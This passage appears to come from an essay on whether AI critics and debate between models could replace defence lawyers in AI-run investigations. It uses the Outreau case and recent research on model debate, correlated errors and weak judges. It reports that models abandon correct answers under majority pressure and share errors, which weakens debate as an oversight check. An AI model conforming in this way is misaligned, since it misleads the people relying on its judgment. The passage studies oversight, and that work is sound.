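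10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the copies instead talk until they all agree, the group is right only 60 percent of the time, because right copies are as likely to change their answer as wrong ones. But voting makes mistakes more likely when a misleading file leads each copy to favor the wrong answer. If each copy has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the vote is right 32 percent of the time, and adding votes lowers that further.

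Debate would work better if copies of a model didn't abandon right answers. When Choi and colleagues froze each copy's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 83 percent. An investigator couldn't do this without already knowing the truth.

### Drift into agreement

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that AI debaters gave up correct answers for incorrect ones, and that promising them a reward for being correct did not appear to help. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this largely to training on human ratings, which tends to penalise confrontation.

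In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues set up panels of model judges and instructed some to hold a true general belief about a topic and others a false one. The judges read a debate, gave their verdicts and then discussed them. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 percent.

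In panels of seven copies, this pressure moved minority judges away from the right answer more often than towards it. Those instructed to hold the true belief abandoned it in 16.5 percent of cases, while those given the false belief switched to the true one in only 8.6 percent. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas, the figures were 11 and 28 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Diversity seems to help, although the design does not separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

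Even when the models in a debate are different, the majority can outvote the one that is right, whereas a defence lawyer who loses an argument in the judge's office can at least try to appeal. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different companies debated. The majority was right in 74.3 percent of cases, and the outvoted model was right in another 10 percent.

### How often models make the same mistake

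Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

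*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that in another pool of 15 leading models, all 15 failed on about 3 percent of questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

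People taking the same exam would also share mistakes, because some wrong options are tempting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough comparison between models and people. The forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, asking GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. They were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The effective number of independent judges is:

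3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

To see what this means for an investigation, suppose that an AI investigator gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in 10 percent of cases, and that a critic from another company is wrong equally often. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is:

0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06

So the critic would repeat about 60 percent of the investigator's mistakes and object to the rest. The chance that the investigator was wrong would rise from 10 percent to 50 percent when the critic disagreed, but fall only to about 7 percent when it agreed. An objection would therefore be a good reason to stop and check, but agreement would provide little reassurance.

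The problem is worse when the systems share a file. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a small tribunal that checked 300 factual claims against fixed packets of evidence. An advocate and a challenger proposed findings backed by quotations, and software checked that the quotations were real. An auditor then judged what each one established, without seeing which conclusion it was meant to support. A fixed rule turned the surviving findings into a verdict.

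A single model judged 186 claims correctly, and a vote of five readings judged 196 correctly. The tribunal, built from the same model, got 164 right, mainly because it often declined to decide. When the single model's verdict was used wherever the tribunal abstained, the total rose to 195. Using an auditor from another company did not make the tribunal's errors more independent. Larger Qwen and Gemma models, which come from different companies, also judged the claims alone. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. They had read the same packet, much as the reviewers at Outreau had all relied on one judge's file.

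### Two sides before a judge

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from new facts rather than better argument.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the harder situation, in which nothing was hidden from the judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique brought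 nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. But a judge can check a program by working through an example, and a witness's memory is much harder to check that way.

Carro and colleagues also had people judge disputes about unfamiliar technologies. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after reading a debate, a modest success given that guessing would have scored 50. Hearing one consultant did not improve it. Combining people's verdicts by vote gave 62.5 percent. Among model judges that had not been told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, most of the other commercial models showed no significant change, and one small open model got much worse.

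Weak judges may need a less combative format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3 points better when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3 points worse.

### What an opponent supplies

Lon Fuller valued opposing advocates because they keep a decision-maker's mind open, and a judged debate between AI systems can do some of that. A defence lawyer at her best does more, because she brings an interest in winning, facts the investigator lacks, the power to demand further steps, and a route to an outside decision-maker. If investigations can go wrong when any one of these is missing, a critic inside the system that cannot supply all four cannot fully replace an opponent.

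Dominique Wiel filed 129 requests for release from prison, and his own freedom depended on them. A program could easily file as many, but it would have no comparable stake in the result. Developers can imitate Wiel's interest in winning by assigning a model to one side and forbidding it to switch. The imitation may be imperfect, since human devil's advocates are less effective than sincere dissenters, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. An operator who finds the model's criticism inconvenient can also soften it by editing the model's instructions.

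An AI critic may lack the same facts as the investigator. Pierre Martel's golf alibi reached the file through his lawyer. A critic could have noticed that the accusation gave an exact date and asked where he was that day, but could not have supplied the answer. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence from their packets, the single model still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and its tribunal did so on 38. A critic with access to official records could fill some gaps, but often only the suspect knows which record to look for.

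**The power to demand further steps.** At least five suspects asked for separate confrontations, and Burgaud refused. An internal critic could have more power than their lawyers had, because engineers could prevent the system from proceeding until it had carried out the step the critic requested. This power is probably the easiest of the four to build. But the organisation that wants the case finished could switch off this restriction unless the law prevented it.

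Myriam Badaoui withdrew her accusations at Saint-Omer in front of jurors who did not answer to Burgaud. An AI model that judges a debate within an investigation is part of that investigation, whichever company made it. The law could require the AI system to send unresolved objections to a court, but the independent decision would then come from the court.

An internal critic can therefore represent someone else's interest and, with legal protection, have real power. But it cannot have the suspect's first-hand knowledge, and someone outside the system has to decide.

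### The case for an internal critic

François Mourmand came before the Douai judges eight times without a lawyer, so his only alternative to an internal critic was no critic. Such a critic would also need little computing time, since the tribunal of Pavlíček and colleagues took less than two minutes per claim on one machine. A system could reread the whole file after every interview, on behalf of every suspect, and might well have flagged that one of Franck Lavier's alleged victims had not yet been born. It might also have flagged that Grenon first described three strangers and later named Daniel Legrand.

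An internal critic could also start work before there is a suspect to defend. In the Morin case, a critic given the detectives' plan for the interview about the kitchen clock could have objected to it before the girl's mother changed her account.

However, a critic with similar training would miss many of the investigator's mistakes, and if both used the same file, its gaps would mislead them both. The critic would also have no client to tell it when the file was wrong, whereas Karine Duchochois and her lawyer could dispute the written record of a hearing because they had been in the room. Judges might treat the critic's silence as further approval, or governments might treat the critic as a reason to spend less on defence lawyers. For suspects like Mourmand, a critic would still be better than nothing, provided that nobody counted its agreement as evidence.

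### Giving the defence the record

A mixed design would keep the internal critic and add a real opponent. The AI investigator would have to keep a full record of its work, including the questions it asked, the order in which it read the evidence, the leads it dropped and the critic's objections. The defence would receive this record during the investigation, along with a model under the defence's control. The lawyer could tell that model what the client knew without revealing it to the investigator, and could rerun the analysis without a disputed statement.

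The defence would also be entitled to a limited number of new inquiries, such as an alibi check or a separate interview. The investigator could refuse further requests only by taking them to a human judge. The French rule of 2007 on separate confrontations was a small step in this direction.

Letting the defence choose a different model would help less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones, but the small ones were much less accurate. Another leading model would make many of the same errors. The client's information and the defence's own goal probably matter more than which model the defence uses. The human judge matters too, since people in the debate experiment gained from hearing two sides while most model judges did not.

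Some lawyers would not use these rights, just as some in Texas never opened the evidence disclosed to them. The critic's unresolved objections should therefore go to the judge even when the defence asks for nothing. A guilty suspect could also use early access to the record to pressure witnesses or prepare a false account, so a judge would sometimes have to delay access to part of it and set a date for its release.

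The mixed design could fail in ways that only testing would reveal. None of these experiments let a debater represent a client who knew private facts, order an inquiry and argue before an outside judge all at once. Researchers could start with simulated cases, including some in which an innocent suspect knows of an alibi that is not in the file. They could then compare an internal critic with a defence that can question the suspect and demand checks, and count how many false and how many true accusations each one stops.
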